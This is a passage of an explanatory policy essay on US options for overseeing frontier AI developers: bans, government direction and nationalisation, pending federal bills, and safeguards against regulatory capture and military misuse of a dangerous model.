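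A ban leaves companies fewer decisions to influence than case-by-case approval does, but they would fight over the definition of superintelligence. The bill's summary counts a system as superintelligent if it matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists further criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured systems without permission. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Britain's hardest test network in every run, so officials might be able to argue that the ban covers models already on sale.

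Sacks fears that a federal department of AI would refuse to approve models until companies had dealt with "disinformation and misinformation and dissonant thought". He was talking about Democrats, but any administration would have the same leverage. Congress could reduce that leverage by limiting the grounds for blocking a model to a list that excludes opinions in its output.

### Directing and owning

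A government can direct a company without buying it. Under the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, the president can require companies to fill defence orders before other work. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI as capable as people at all kinds of thinking. Despite the name, the program would have relied on long contracts with private companies and a high defence priority for their supplies.

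Officials who direct a company learn its plans, but not necessarily whether its safety tests are any good. The company can gain contracts and subsidies. The Act also protects anyone who obeys an order under it from liability for resulting damages, though lawyers disagree about how far this protection reaches. Even informal direction can favour some companies over others. Ball wrote in June that OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request, which would have given those companies an advantage over everyone else.

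Nationalisation would go further. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the American government would end up running a single project to build superintelligence, because no start-up could handle it. A national project could end the race between American companies and guard its models as closely as nuclear secrets. It would also remove the commercial reasons to hide bad test results.

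Ministers wouldn't understand a laboratory just because the state owned it. Mostly the same engineers and managers would run it, and they would have budgets and careers to protect. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission took part in nuclear tests in Nevada and also assured people living downwind that they were safe. In 1990 Congress apologised and set up compensation for people who had become ill. A separate body that measured the fallout might have warned the people downwind.

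In 2024 Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively concluded that a single Western project would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power. It would also leave no rival supplier or reluctant company to refuse an order. Congress can repeal a reporting duty, but a national project would be hard to reverse because the officials who controlled it would have strong reasons, and unusually good tools, to keep it.

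### The federal bills in December 2026

By early December, Congress had not passed a law giving an agency general power to block frontier models.

The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use, but only if that activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". That wording guards against arbitrary orders but might make officials act too late, and even Fathom wants them to have tools to act earlier. As introduced, the bill would also stop states from imposing certain duties of their own. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws, but she had not published its text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

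The AI Kill Switch Act, which was with the House Homeland Security Committee, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident and fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a DMV*, put Anthropic on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, or about $178 million a day. A company of that size might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to comply. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others, so it might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, although its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in it.

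Senators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that their draft would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

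Democrats will control both houses from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Any strong law will probably need either Trump's signature or many Republicans voting to override his veto. According to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, said he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk.

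### Safeguards against capture and misuse

Capture and misuse can both begin with a secret that a company shares with a few officials. A developer that wants to hide a dangerous result and an official who wants to use the model can make a deal if nobody else knows about it. Several safeguards could make such a deal harder, though each has a drawback.

**Legislatures.** The AI Incident Reporting Act would make developers report dangerous activity to the Commerce Department within seven days. In the most serious cases, the department would have to notify congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. But companies and agencies can win over legislators too. From 1946, the Atomic Energy Commission had to keep a joint committee of Congress "fully and currently informed".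 The committee came to champion nuclear power, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

Senate negotiators wanted companies to be able to challenge a government block on a model's release in federal court. This protects a company from a vindictive official, but a judge who wrongly suspends a block can't recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. Courts are also a weaker check when they hear only one side. The secret US surveillance court, which usually hears only from the government, rejected 11 of nearly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012, although officials changed or withdrew others before it ruled.

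**Separate evaluators.** The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split these jobs in a 1974 law. An AI testing body could similarly stay outside the defence ministry and the intelligence services, and be banned from lending them its models. The drawback is that intelligence services know a great deal about attackers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which issued the warning after Zero Energy, is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Evaluators could take advice from such an agency without giving it models, but the agency would then learn of some threats later.

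If an agency publishes its standards and results, companies can spot favours to a rival and citizens can see what officials asked for. But publishing a working method of attack would help criminals, so the agency should withhold it while the owners of the vulnerable software make repairs. Security researchers often allow 90 days for this. Officials tend to stretch such exceptions, so the secrecy could end after a fixed period unless a judge extended it.

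**Limits on government use.** A law could forbid officials to use AI for mass surveillance of citizens, even if their contracts with developers allow it. The EU's AI Act would not stop the military or intelligence agencies from doing this, because it exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A strict limit might prevent officials from using AI in ways that would help in an emergency, and it does little if nobody can detect violations.

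Inspectors general investigate a department from inside and report to legislators as well as to its head. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap a former adviser to Trump's campaign. But inspectors general usually find abuses only after they happen, and a president can try to remove them, as Trump did in January 2025 when he dismissed about 17. A judge later ruled the dismissals illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

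*Responsive Regulation* (Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, 1992) proposes tripartism, which would give a public-interest group all the information the regulator has, a seat in the regulator's negotiations with companies, and the same right to take companies to court. A company would then have to capture the group as well as the regulator. If each independently stayed silent about a real danger 30% of the time, both would stay silent 9% of the time. But if each also independently raised a false alarm 10% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm would rise from 10% to 19%.

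Tripartism works most naturally in a factory, where a union can represent the people at risk. Frontier AI puts almost everyone at risk, so somebody has to choose which group represents them. A group that takes money from a developer's investors might be too lenient, while one whose donors want AI stopped might reject every compromise. Ayres and Braithwaite would let groups compete for the position. The chosen group's staff would become targets for spies, so a version of tripartism for AI might give them test results and the agency's correspondence but not the models. Ayres and Braithwaite designed tripartism to prevent capture, but a group that read the correspondence would also notice if the army asked to use one of the models.

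### A dangerous model that the army wants

Suppose a test shows that an unreleased model can secretly take over the control systems of power stations. Criminals could use it to black out a city, and the army would like to be able to do the same to an enemy.

Under Ball's transparency bill, the developer's staff learn this first. The company has to disclose how it evaluates and reduces such risks, but perhaps not this result. Only the company can decide whether to release the model, warn the power stations, or sell to the army. If the AI Incident Reporting Act also applied, the Commerce Department and congressional leaders would soon know, and the department could tell the intelligence agencies. Neither law would let them stop the release.

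Under Amodei's principles, the testers, the agency and the embedded evaluators all learn of the danger. The agency can block the model's release and internal use, and the company can't use it to build a successor during the waiting period. But none of the five principles limits what the government may do with the model. An official could offer to lift the block if the company sold the army a version without safeguards, and the company might have $1.2 billion at stake. Both would then want to keep the deal secret. A law could make such deals harder by forbidding the agency to discuss sales and requiring it to tell a legislative committee whenever another part of government asks for a blocked model.

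Under a single national project, the director and the head of government learn about a model's dangers first, and the army perhaps the same day. A few people judge how serious the danger is, decide whether to use the model, and choose who else to tell. Power station operators might be the last to know, because fixing their systems publicly would let the enemy fix its own.

The National Security Agency faced a similar choice over a flaw in Microsoft Windows, which it reportedly used for more than five years before telling the company. Someone stole the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017. The following month, attackers used it in the WannaCry ransomware attack, which disrupted at least a third of England's NHS trusts, even though Microsoft had released a fix in March.

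A law could require whoever finds such a weakness to tell the power stations within 90 days, even if the army objects. The army would then lose much of the weapon's value. A legislature could allow wartime exceptions, but it would have to know about the model before approving one.
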